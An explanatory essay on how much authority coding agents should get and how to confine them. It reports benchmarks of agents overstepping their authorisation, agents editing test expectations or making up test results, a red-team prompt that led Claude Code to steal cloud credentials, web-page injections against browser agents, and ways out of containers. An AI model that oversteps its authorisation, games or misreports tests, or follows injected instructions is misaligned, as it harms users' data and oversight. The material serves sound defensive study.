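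The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and in 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, agent program and reasoning setting. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completing it didn't indicate that the agent had stayed within its authorisation. More reasoning made almost no difference. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures of the job (23.5%) than when their material contained a planted malicious instruction (17.6%). Stopping prompt injection would therefore leave much of the overstepping unaddressed. The tasks come from known failures, so 19.2% isn't the rate for everyday requests. The benchmark also counted only oversteps that the researchers had listed in advance, so it may have missed others.

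Stating the scope explicitly helps, though estimates of how much vary widely. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three models on 76 scenarios, each written with and without a paragraph stating what the user consented to. Removing the paragraph raised the rate of overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 500 scenarios in which other features, such as the style of the prompt, also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Qu and colleagues treat the larger effect as an upper bound for cases especially sensitive to wording.

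Naming the exact target of an action may matter more than describing the goal. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on smaller and older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, with 2,208 instructions for maintaining code and servers. When the instruction named one unique object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted did the right thing and nothing more. When it used a vague phrase such as "the old one", the figure was 8.6%, because agents picked a plausible object and went ahead. Agents acted about as often on shared or live systems, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it (64.0% of runs), as on contained ones (65.5%).

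Pochampally's results also suggest that the problem is largely what users leave unstated. Given a written policy, three models correctly decided whether to act or ask in 97.3% to 100% of cases. When requests were ambiguous, models were less cautious when doing a task than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of trials when judging a proposed action, but ended only 4.2% of trials with a question when doing the task itself. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, although this is only a correlation.

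Agents also tend to use more power than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, more often after a tool had failed. The best models did this less than 10% of the time. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models may treat a missing optional feature as permission to use a more powerful tool that offers it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as giving them more permission than anyone had granted.

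These benchmarks mostly concern agents that run commands immediately, but an agent can also go beyond the user's request in a program that the user keeps. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to move an old database to a new structure. All four opened a settings file that the task did not permit them to read, and copied live credentials from it into the migration script. Anyone who later received the script would also have received the credentials.

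In *SNARE*, coding agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks. *SNARE* steered its tests towards scenarios that had already caused trouble, and describes the figure as the rate at which overstepping could be provoked, not the rate in normal use. OpenHands did worst, averaging 36.2%, although *Overeager Coding Agents* had found it the most restrained of the same four products. Unlike that earlier benchmark, *SNARE* counted every unrequested addition or deletion of a file. Because their results differ so much, neither benchmark is a good guide to which product deserves more authority.

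### When someone else supplies the instructions

A user's request may contain instructions that someone else wrote. In February 2026 Anthropic ran a controlled exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. The prompt came in an email that looked like a colleague's request for an ordinary favour, with text ready to paste. The text included routine setup steps and an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times.

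The number comes from one prompt that a security researcher designed to succeed, so it doesn't measure how often harmful prompts succeed in general. Anthropic's explanation applies more widely. Its model-level defences assess actions against the user's intent, and they had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

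The employee's case meets the terms of the argument from the request, since the employee was entitled to use the credentials and asked for the steps that Claude carried out. But the employee had not understood what the request meant, and an operating system cannot tell a pasted request from one the user has thought through. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach and blocking the outgoing message. Users would do well to treat a prompt copied from a stranger as cautiously as a program from a stranger. A copied prompt can also reach agents that nobody meant to instruct. When Anthropic's staff used Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss the prompt that had worked, somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack.

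Even when the user's request is sound, a malicious web page can mislead the agent that reads it. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested browser agents, which operate websites for a user, running on two commercial models. The agents visited a page containing a two-sentence note. In all 73 undefended runs of the main evaluation, they approved access to an account or registered an address to receive data, although the user's task had named neither. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise such access, seven of ten attacks on access approval still succeeded.

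The user did nothing wrong here, and the request is useful as a limit on what the agent may do. *The Agent Clicks Approve* recommends checking, at the point where the action completes, each grant of access against what the user's task named. For the invoice script, this check would block every website except the one for exchange rates, whatever an invoice or a web page had led the model to write.

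### The employer's machine and the dangerous request

On an employer's computer, the argument can fail at the start, because the files belong to the company or its customers. Being able to open them doesn't entitle an employee to do anything they like with them. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) distinguishes authorisation from technical permission, which means only that the platform will not stop an action. If an engineer restarts another team's service without being asked, that counts as an incident, even though the system accepted the command. Better settings can't fully close this gap, because permissions are broad and change slowly, while people's assignments are narrow and may change every hour.

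An employee can't pass on an authorisation that they never had. But an agent that runs under the employee's account gets all of the account's technical permissions, and it may not know the unwritten rules that limit how the employee uses them. Alpert therefore expects companies to give agents their own credentials, without all the permissions of the person who started them. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a similar experimental feature. The agent runs under a separate account with limited permissions, and the user shares files with it as they would with a colleague. The preview gives the agent access to folders such as Documents, Desktop and Pictures, where many people keep most of their important files. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a blend of the two.

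Sometimes the user wants the dangerous action itself. Suppose the owner of the invoices asks for a script that permanently erases ten years of them, and understands what this means. The owner has fully authorised the deletion, at least if no law requires the records to be kept and nobody else has to answer for the loss. A system that limits authority need not block the request, since it can let the script delete only that one folder. Assurance matters more here than it did for the spreadsheet, because a mistake could permanently erase this year's invoices, which the owner has not agreed to lose. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested hardly reacted to higher stakes, so the owner shouldn't count on the model to be more careful.

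Anthropic's category of user misuse includes people who tell an agent to run a damaging command that they don't understand, as well as people who intend harm. A user can accept a risk to their own files, but not on behalf of people whose addresses appear in invoices the code can read, or the owner of a server it might attack.

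## Can approving, reading or testing the code make it trusted?

Requesting a program gives the user no assurance about how it will behave. They can then approve each action before it happens, read or scan the code, test it, or ask for a proof. To justify running the code with the user's full authority, these checks would have to rule out every harmful thing the program might do with that authority, including things the user never thought of.

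### Approving each action

Claude Code launched with approval prompts as its main protection. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing them, running commands or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention the more of them they saw, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can mostly work without asking, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

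Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97% and reports a more direct test of how carefully people review commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers' own files weren't at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual, but the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also argues that repeated approvals may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

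Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions and blocks some of them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in this mode on every plan. Anthropic says the second model catches about 83% of overeager actions, meaning steps that go beyond what the user authorised, but *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows that this figure is based on only 52 real actions. The model also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In the later study, it stopped 89% of the commands shown to the testers, but those were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action often looks like sensible problem-solving.

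The gate receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the gate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The gate therefore has the same trouble as the agent in working out what a request covers. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes.

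### Code that runs before the question

An approval prompt can't protect users from code that runs before the prompt appears. When a user opens a new project folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a command to run at startup, and Claude Code processed the settings before asking. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait to read a project's settings until the user accepts the folder.

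NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw of this kind that version 1.0.111 fixed. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes another, in which just checking a package manager's version could run a project's code. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068* describes a later, related flaw in versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83. A malicious project could pass for a folder the user already trusted and so skip the question. Version 2.1.84 fixed it.

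### What the prompt leaves out

An approval prompt may not show the user what matters, even if it appears in time. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They give the example of an agent that asks to build a project that includes a malicious package. The user sees an ordinary build command, but running it lets the package read the user's login key. Automatic filters have the same weakness, because they inspect the text of a command, and a command that deletes a file can be written in countless ways.

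Sometimes the problem lies in a step before the one that needs approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and the approval prompt doesn't show what the report contains.

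Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
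| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, and the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the simplest prompt. They would probably do worse in daily work, where unsafe requests are rare and less expected.

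### Consent Integrity

A prompt is even less useful if the agent writes it. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) points out that coding agents often describe their own actions in approval prompts, so an agent under an attacker's control can show a harmless description and run something else. Weng's remedy is a property called Consent Integrity, which borrows from digital signatures the rule that the document on the screen must match the one being signed. It requires a mediator, a program outside the agent that intercepts every action with real consequences. There are four conditions:

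1. The mediator works out what to show from the action itself, never from the agent's description.
2. The display includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data is going or whether a deletion is permanent, even if the command is disguised.
3. The prompt and the user's answer travel over a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer.
4. Only the exact action that the user approved may run.

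No mediator can meet the second condition for every possible action. Weng therefore accepts a weaker version, in which the mediator applies the label "uninspectable" to any action it can't classify and asks the user about it.

Weng tested a prototype on two collections that other people had compiled. The first yielded 1,330 commands that abuse ordinary Unix tools, and the prototype silently let 10.0% of them pass. The second contained 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0% of them uninspectable.

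Both results depend on a list of tools that the prototype trusts. Every abuse that passed silently used a tool on the list, while most of the ordinary commands were uninspectable only because their tool wasn't on it. A longer list would spare users many prompts but let more abuses through, and a shorter one would do the opposite. Weng concludes that a mediator of this kind can be tuned to reduce either prompts or missed abuses, but can't avoid the trade-off between them.

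The 10.0% figure may also overstate the prototype's practical usefulness. The prototype identified a specific danger in only 405 of the 1,330 abuses and marked another 792 uninspectable. Users would see the same label on most harmless commands, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that many would soon approve such commands out of habit. The prototype also assumes that the agent can't tamper with the prompt or bypass the mediator, and preventing a bypass would take a sandbox.

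Binding an approval to an exact command doesn't limit the command's side effects. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested an approved command that records a project's current changes. The project's settings made it include every modified file. The command ran exactly as approved, but in 9 of 20 runs it also recorded a private notes file that the approval didn't cover. Wang built a token that ties each approval to details such as the agent, the session and the command's text. The token stopped a different agent from using the approval, but it made no significant difference to how often the notes file was recorded, because none of those details had changed.

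Another option is to ask the user about effects that have already happened but can still be reversed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. This works for files, but it can't reverse the leak of a password that has already been sent to another machine.

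### Reading and scanning

A user who keeps a program can read all of it before running it. The invoice script might be 60 lines long, and a programmer could check in a few minutes that it names one folder, one website and one spreadsheet. For longer programs, people often use static analysis tools, which examine code without running it.

No tool can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. Suppose one could. Take any program that deletes nothing, and add a final step that deletes a file. The new program deletes a file if and only if the original finishes, so the tool could also tell whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every yes-or-no question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for every program.

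An analyser must therefore miss some harmful programs, raise false alarms about some safe ones, or sometimes give no answer, as Weng's prototype does. The same limit applies to a language model that reviews code. A sandbox avoids the problem by checking each request when the program makes it, so it doesn't have to predict anything.

Widely used scanners miss far more flaws than theory makes unavoidable. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared two of them with a manual review of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, an older model. The reviewers checked each program for one kind of flaw and found 39% vulnerable. CodeQL, which can trace how data moves through a program, flagged 34% of the vulnerable programs. Semgrep, which matches code against known patterns, flagged 54%, but nearly half of its warnings were false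 alarms.

Combining scanners doesn't solve this. *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* (2026) ran four scanners on 3,700 pieces of generated code. Together they flagged 34.2%, about half as many as a method that checks how a program responds to controlled changes. None of the four found any case of login checks that an outsider could bypass. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that pattern rules can't detect missing permission checks or faults in a program's logic. Unrequested behaviour is hard to find for a similar reason. The code for uploading a file looks the same whether or not the user asked for an upload, and an ordinary scanner has no record of the request.

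Language models are often better reviewers than these scanners. In *Broken by Default*, CodeQL found none of 90 flaws that an automated solver had proved to exist, while the models that wrote the code recognised 70 of 89 when asked to review it. Every program in that test was vulnerable, so it could not measure the rate of false alarms.

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which AI attackers hid exploitable flaws in maintenance work on 14 open-source libraries. Three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 working attacks. They missed at most 2.3% when the attacker had only an ordinary task description and made a single change, but 17% to 24% when the attacker spread the flaw across a long series of real changes. Part of the difficulty was the amount of code to review. On the same 143 attacks, one reviewer caught 90% when it received only the relevant changes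 and 80% when it received the whole series. A reviewer from a second company caught about two thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer had missed, so using both is worthwhile when the code matters.

Reviewers may tire of agents' code much as users tire of prompts. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that agents proposed to public projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. The study did not measure code quality, so the agents may simply have improved. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, and approval of changes written by people fell over the same months.

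### Testing

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A test of the invoice script might check that three sample invoices produce the right total. If the script also sent the invoices to a stranger, the test would still pass, because it checks only the total.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and colleagues asked Claude Code to tidy a folder that contained temporary files, project notes and the only copy of a live system's credentials. It deleted everything, but the check for success still passed because the temporary files were gone. To detect the damage, the researchers had to specify in advance which effects counted as violations, record the agent's actions and compare the folder before and after. A user could do the same for a script, but a list of violations misses any effect that nobody thought to include.

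Tests of normal behaviour also reveal little about security, since most of the working code in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* was vulnerable. Running known attacks against the code gives better evidence. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) explains that this can reveal flaws that static analysis misses because they depend on particular inputs or runtime conditions. However, this testing covers only the attacks that somebody tries.

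Tests are even weaker evidence if the agent can edit them. The reports Zhong and colleagues collected include cases where agents changed a test's expected result instead of fixing the program, and one where an agent made up test results. A user who relies on tests should therefore keep them where the agent can't change them.

Testing suits a program that the user keeps, although a program that passes may still behave differently on another date or with a different invoice. A coding agent's command often runs only once, so its first real run is also its first test unless the agent tries it on a copy of the files.

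### Proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do for most programs. George Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* describes how a computer can use proofs to accept programs from authors it has no reason to trust:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only a certain region of memory.
2. A tool on the recipient's side goes through the program and produces a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
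3. The author supplies a proof of that statement along with the program.
4. A small checker verifies every step of the proof. If the proof is valid, the program can run without further checks for that policy.

Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. The scheme doesn't contradict Turing's result, because the author has to find the proof and the recipient rejects any program that lacks one, even if the program is safe. The author's honesty doesn't matter. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer fits the program and the checker rejects it, or the altered program still obeys the policy. In an early experiment, Necula and Peter Lee used the method for small programs that sort network traffic inside the kernel. Checking each proof took one to three milliseconds.

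Proof checking suits code from a language model, since the model can be unreliable as long as the checker is sound. Models can write programs together with proofs in languages such as Dafny and Lean, whose tools check that a program meets its formal specification. This works best for self-contained code whose correct behaviour is easy to state precisely, such as a sorting routine or a file-format reader. Specialists have also verified much larger software, including the seL4 kernel and most of the CompCert compiler, but this took years of work. An everyday script is hard to verify because it depends on packages, a file system and websites, few of which have a formal specification that a proof could build on.

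For the invoice script, a proof could show that the converted totals are correct for the exchange rates the script received, but not that the website had supplied the right rates. A proof about the totals also wouldn't show that the script uploads nothing, unless the specification or the language ruled out other effects.

With a proof, the user doesn't have to trust the program's author, but does have to trust the specification, the checker, the compiler and the hardware. If the model also writes the specification, somebody has to confirm that it matches what the user meant. They must also look for assumptions that the checker accepts without proof, since a false one can make a faulty program pass. A proof is still worthwhile when the specification is ten lines long and the program is a thousand.

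The most useful policy for the invoice script would be a short list of the permissions its task needs. A sandbox can enforce that list while the script runs, without any proof from the model.

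## How do chroot, jails and containers confine a program?

Unix systems have offered ways to limit a program from outside since the 1970s. The simplest is to run it under a separate user account. Developers later added chroot, jails and containers, each closing some of the gaps in earlier mechanisms. Under all four, the confined program shares a kernel with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in that kernel can defeat any of them.

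### A separate user account

The kernel already controls which accounts can access which files, so a user can create a second account and run untrusted code under it. For the invoice script, the user would give this account permission to read the invoice folder and write to the spreadsheet. The ordinary permission check then stops the script from reading the user's login keys, as long as the permissions on those files exclude other accounts. The script needs no changes and runs at full speed.

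*Coding Agents in KVM* compares several ways to isolate agents on Linux and notes that a dedicated account still exposes every file it has permission to read. On a typical Unix system, those files include most system settings and sometimes other people's home folders. The account doesn't restrict network access either. A script running under it can usually list the programs that other accounts are running, although it can't stop them.

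Coding agents also need a way to install system software, which normally requires administrator rights. Without access to root, the Unix administrator account, an agent can't install or repair much of what a project needs. But root bypasses the permission checks on files, so an agent with unrestricted root can read every account's files, and running it under a separate account no longer protects anything. Solving this requires hiding most of the file system from the agent and limiting its administrator rights to part of the machine.

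### chroot

The chroot system call hides most of the file system from a program. It appeared in Seventh Edition Unix in 1979, according to research by Warner Losh cited by Klara Systems, a FreeBSD support company. In an older account, *Jails* (2000), Kamp and Watson say that the developer Bill Joy added the call in 1982 to build a new release of Unix using only that release's own files. They also say that nobody intended it as a security mechanism.

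A Unix file name that begins with a slash starts from the root directory, the top of the folder tree (unrelated to the root account). The kernel records a root directory for each process, and chroot changes that record. If an administrator sets a process's root directory to /srv/invoices and the program tries to open /etc/passwd, the usual list of accounts, the kernel looks for /srv/invoices/etc/passwd instead. The program has no path to the real list. Any process it starts inherits the same root directory. The program also can't reach the language interpreter and libraries it needs, so somebody has to copy those into the folder first.

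The Linux manual's *chroot(2)* page says that the call changes one step in looking up file names "and does nothing else". Files that the program opened beforehand stay usable, because the kernel looks up a name only when a program opens the file. Chroot doesn't prevent a program from stopping another process or connecting to a website, because neither action involves a file name.

Chroot also doesn't confine a program that runs as root. Kamp and Watson describe three classes of escape that worked because the kernel didn't enforce the new root directory strictly enough. FreeBSD's developers blocked them by tracking that directory and preventing processes from moving back above it. But root has other powers that don't depend on the names of ordinary files. For example, Unix represents a whole disk as a special file, and a root process that can create such a file can read the disk's contents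 without looking up any file names on it. Root can also load new code into the kernel.

Only a privileged process may call chroot, so a program that uses it to confine itself has to start with root privileges and then give them up. This works for a server whose author planned for it, but not for an agent that must keep root to install software.

### FreeBSD jails

Kamp and Watson designed jails for companies that hosted many customers' websites on one machine. Customers wanted to install software and manage their own servers, which required root, but the companies had to keep customers out of each other's files. Jails first appeared in FreeBSD 4.0 in 2000.

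To create a jail, an administrator gives the kernel a folder, a host name and a network address. The kernel attaches a record of these to the process and applies the strengthened version of chroot. Every process started inside the jail inherits the record, and none can leave the jail. The kernel then uses the record in its other checks:

- **Processes.** Before a jailed process can stop or debug another, the kernel checks that both are in the same jail. Lists of running programs leave out everything outside it.
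- **Network.** Whatever address of its own a jailed program asks to use, the kernel substitutes the jail's address. It does the same with the special address that programs use to contact their own machine.
- **Administrator power.** FreeBSD's kernel had about 260 checks for root privileges, and Kamp and Watson let a jailed root pass only about 35 of them. A jailed root can delete any file or stop any process in the jail, but it can't load code into the kernel, create device files or change the network configuration.

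Root inside a jail gets no privilege unless a developer has explicitly allowed it, so a driver written later denies jailed root's privileged requests by default. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Jails added only about 400 lines of code, but their safety still depended on the rest of the kernel.

Kamp and Watson doubted that the alternative, splitting root's power into separate permissions, would work well. In their example, a backup program with permission to read every file could read the keys and passwords of every account, which would in effect let it become any user. They also expected the extra complexity to lead tired administrators to leave everything open.

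The network restriction controls only the address a program connects from, so a jailed invoice script could send the invoices to any website unless the administrator added a firewall rule for the jail's address. Kamp and Watson did not try to close covert channels. Their first version also had no way to divide processor time between jails, so one busy jail could slow down the others. FreeBSD has since added limits on processor time.

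### Linux containers

Linux containers combine several kernel features that developers added at different times. A container manager, such as Docker or Podman, applies these features to a group of processes. The manager starts from an image, a package of files containing a program, its libraries and usually a small Linux installation. When a user starts a container, Docker creates a set of namespaces and control groups for it and restricts which system calls it can make.

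A namespace gives a group of processes their own version of a resource that the whole machine normally shares. The *namespaces* page of the Linux Programmer's Manual lists eight kinds.

| Namespace | What it separates | Effect on the invoice script |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | The arrangement of the file tree | It can name only the image's files and any folders the user adds |
| Process ID | Process numbers | It can't list or stop programs outside |
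| Network | Network devices, addresses and ports | It has no connection until the manager provides one |
| User | User and group numbers | It can be root inside and an ordinary user outside |
| IPC | Certain message queues and shared memory | It can't use them to communicate with programs outside |
| UTS | The machine's name | It can't rename the user's computer |
| Time | Clocks that count from startup | Almost none |
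| Cgroup | The view of the control group tree | It can't tell where its own group sits in the tree |

A mount namespace can hide files more thoroughly than chroot. "Mounting" a disk or folder means attaching it to the file tree, and each mount namespace has its own list of what is attached where. The container manager can build a new tree from the image and detach the old one, so nothing is left above the new root directory for the program to return to.

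Namespaces control what a program can reach, while control groups limit how much of the machine it can use. Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, explains that control groups form a tree in which every process belongs to exactly one group. A new process starts in its parent's group, so a program can't escape a limit by starting other processes, and no group can exceed the limits of the groups above it. Administrators can limit processor time, memory, disk traffic and the number of processes. For example, allowing a group 50,000 microseconds in every 100,000 limits it to half of one processor's time.

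The limit on processes is separate because a program that keeps copying itself may use up all the process numbers before it runs out of memory. An administrator can also stop every process in a group at once, even while the program is starting new ones. The first FreeBSD jails had no equivalent.

All these limits default to "max", which means no limit, so they give a container no protection unless somebody sets them. Heo adds that the accounting for memory isn't quite complete. The disk limits restrict only the speed of reads and writes, so preventing an invoice script from filling the disk takes a separate quota.

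Linux also divides root's power into pieces, which Kamp and Watson had advised against. The pieces are called capabilities, although they are permissions and not capabilities in Hardy's sense. The Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page lists 41, including ones for changing the owner of a file, setting the clock and loading code into the kernel. Docker removes most of them by default, so root in a container has much less power than root on the host, the machine that runs the container.

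Capabilities divide root's powers unevenly. One of them, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many operations that, according to the manual, it could plausibly be called "the new root" and kernel developers should stop adding to it. Docker's default settings leave it out. Another capability lets a program read any file regardless of its permissions, which is the power the backup program has in Kamp and Watson's example. The number of capabilities a container keeps is therefore a poor guide to the harm the container could do.

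A process that gives up a capability can't normally regain it, though it may do so by running a program file that carries special privileges. Container managers have a setting that prevents this. The invoice script needs no Linux capabilities, so its user can remove them all.

### Rootless containers

Docker's daemon traditionally runs as root. Unless the administrator maps the container's users to different user numbers on the host, root inside a container is also user 0 outside it, though with fewer capabilities than root normally has. A program that broke out of the container could then act as the owner of the system's most important files.

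User namespaces let both the container manager and its containers run without root on the host. The Linux manual's *user_namespaces(7)* page explains how the kernel translates between user numbers inside and outside the namespace. Each line of the translation table gives the start of a range inside, the matching start outside and the length of the range. If a line contains 0, 100000 and 65536, for instance, root (user 0) inside the container is user 100000 outside, and user 1 is user 100001. When a program in the container opens a file, the kernel translates the program's user number and then makes the ordinary permission check.

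Root in a user namespace holds every Linux capability, but only over things that belong to that namespace. When a program running as this root user tries to change the machine's name, the kernel checks whether the program has the necessary capability in the user namespace that owns the name. It does, so the kernel allows the change, which affects only the container. If the program tries to set the calendar clock, the kernel refuses, because the clock doesn't belong to any namespace. The kernel also blocks it from loading kernel code or creating device files. A coding agent can therefore install packages as root inside the container without being root on the user's computer.

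According to Docker's *Rootless mode* page, Docker can also run its daemon without root privileges, so a flaw in the daemon no longer gives an attacker root. In this mode, however, Docker doesn't support AppArmor, a Linux system for setting per-program policies, and it can enforce resource limits only with version 2 of control groups and the service manager systemd.

Rootless containers protect the system better than they protect the user's own data. In the usual rootless setup, Docker and Podman map root inside the container to the account of the person who started it. A program that escapes therefore can't take over the system, but it can read that person's documents and login keys, which may be what the attacker wanted. On a laptop with one owner, it is safer to start the container from a separate account, or to run the program as a non-root user inside the container, which maps to a user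 ID that no account on the laptop uses.

### What the invoice script could still reach

The table compares the mechanisms in their usual configurations, except that the row for jails describes the first version.

| Mechanism | Files | Processes | Network | Users | Memory and processor time | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Whatever its permissions allow | Can usually list others but not stop them | No restriction | An ordinary user | No special limits | Shared |
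| chroot | One folder and its contents | No restriction beyond the account's | No restriction | No change, and root can get out | No special limits | Shared |
| FreeBSD jail (2000) | One folder and its contents | Only those in the jail | One address of its own, any destination | Root with power only inside the jail | Ordinary limits per process, none per jail | Shared |
| Linux container | The image and any added folders | Only those in the container | Its own network, usually with internet access | Root with reduced power | Limited if somebody sets limits | Shared |
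| Rootless container | The image and any added folders | Only those in the container | Its own network, usually with internet access | Root inside, an ordinary user outside | Limited if somebody sets limits and the system supports them | Shared |

Suppose the user gives the invoice script access to the invoices and the spreadsheet in each case. Under a separate account, the script could still read any file open to everyone and contact any website or any other device on the local network.

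With chroot, the script would no longer have a path to the user's login keys. But if it ran under the user's own account, it could stop the user's other programs, including an open editor with unsaved work. It could also use all the computer's memory and send the invoices anywhere.

A jail or a container would protect the other programs, but the script could still upload the invoices to a stranger. It could also overwrite the spreadsheet with nonsense, since its job is to write to that file. A rootless container gives the script the same access as an ordinary one, and the difference matters only if the script or an attacker breaks out.

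None of these mechanisms limits the script to the exchange-rate website by default. The user can turn off a container's network access, which suits a script that only adds up totals. The invoice script needs to reach one website, so it also needs egress control.

### One kernel for every container

Programs in different containers on the same machine all send their system calls to the same kernel, even though each container looks like a separate computer from the inside. Namespaces, control groups and capabilities are records in that kernel's memory, so if a flaw lets a program run its own code inside the kernel, the program can change or ignore all of them. It can then read the host's files and take over the other containers. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, concludes that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape, and recommends stronger isolation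 than a standard container for code that an agent generates. The paper reports no measurements of how often such attacks succeed.

User namespaces show how hard these checks are to get right. Before Linux 5.12, a root process that lacked the capability for attaching privileges to program files could get around the restriction by creating a new user namespace. Kernel developers fixed this by requiring the capability before a process could map root's user ID into the new namespace. Only a process already running as root could exploit the flaw.

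Rootless containers still share the host's kernel, and in one respect they increase the risk. Since Linux 3.8, an ordinary program has been able to create a user namespace and hold every capability inside it. The program can then call parts of the kernel that only administrators could previously use, and a flaw in those parts may help it escape. An administrator has to weigh this risk against the benefit of running the container manager without root.

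A container shares the host's kernel, but a script that mixes up two folders will almost never exploit a kernel flaw, so a container protects well against accidental errors. It protects less well against a malicious package, or an agent with the skill and a reason to look for a way out. System-call filters reduce this risk by limiting the kernel code a program can reach. gVisor puts a separate program between the container and the host kernel, and a microVM gives the code its own kernel.

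A container uses the host's kernel, so rebuilding its image updates the programs inside it but not the kernel, which the user has to update on the host. *Coding Agents in KVM* notes that some desktop container products run their containers inside a virtual machine. These containers share the virtual machine's kernel, and an attacker who escapes from one still has to get out of the virtual machine.

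### Common configuration errors

A program may not need a kernel flaw to do harm if the user has given the container too much access. The simplest mistake is to mount a whole home folder in the container so that an agent can work on one project. The mount namespace still hides the rest of the computer, but the home folder contains the documents and login keys that the container was supposed to protect. The user can avoid this by mounting only the folders the task needs and making them read-only where possible. The invoice script, for example, needs a read-only invoice folder and a separate folder for the spreadsheet.

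Another error is to give the container access to the container manager so that an agent can start its own containers. People usually do this by mounting the socket, a special file through which programs send commands to the Docker daemon. The daemon normally runs as root and will create a container with access to any folder on the host, so a program that can command it has roughly the same power as root on the host. This makes the daemon another confused deputy. *Coding Agents in KVM* presents KVM-Agent, a system that keeps the host's container sockets out of the agent's environment. Podman's ordinary commands don't use a daemon, so there is usually no such socket to expose.

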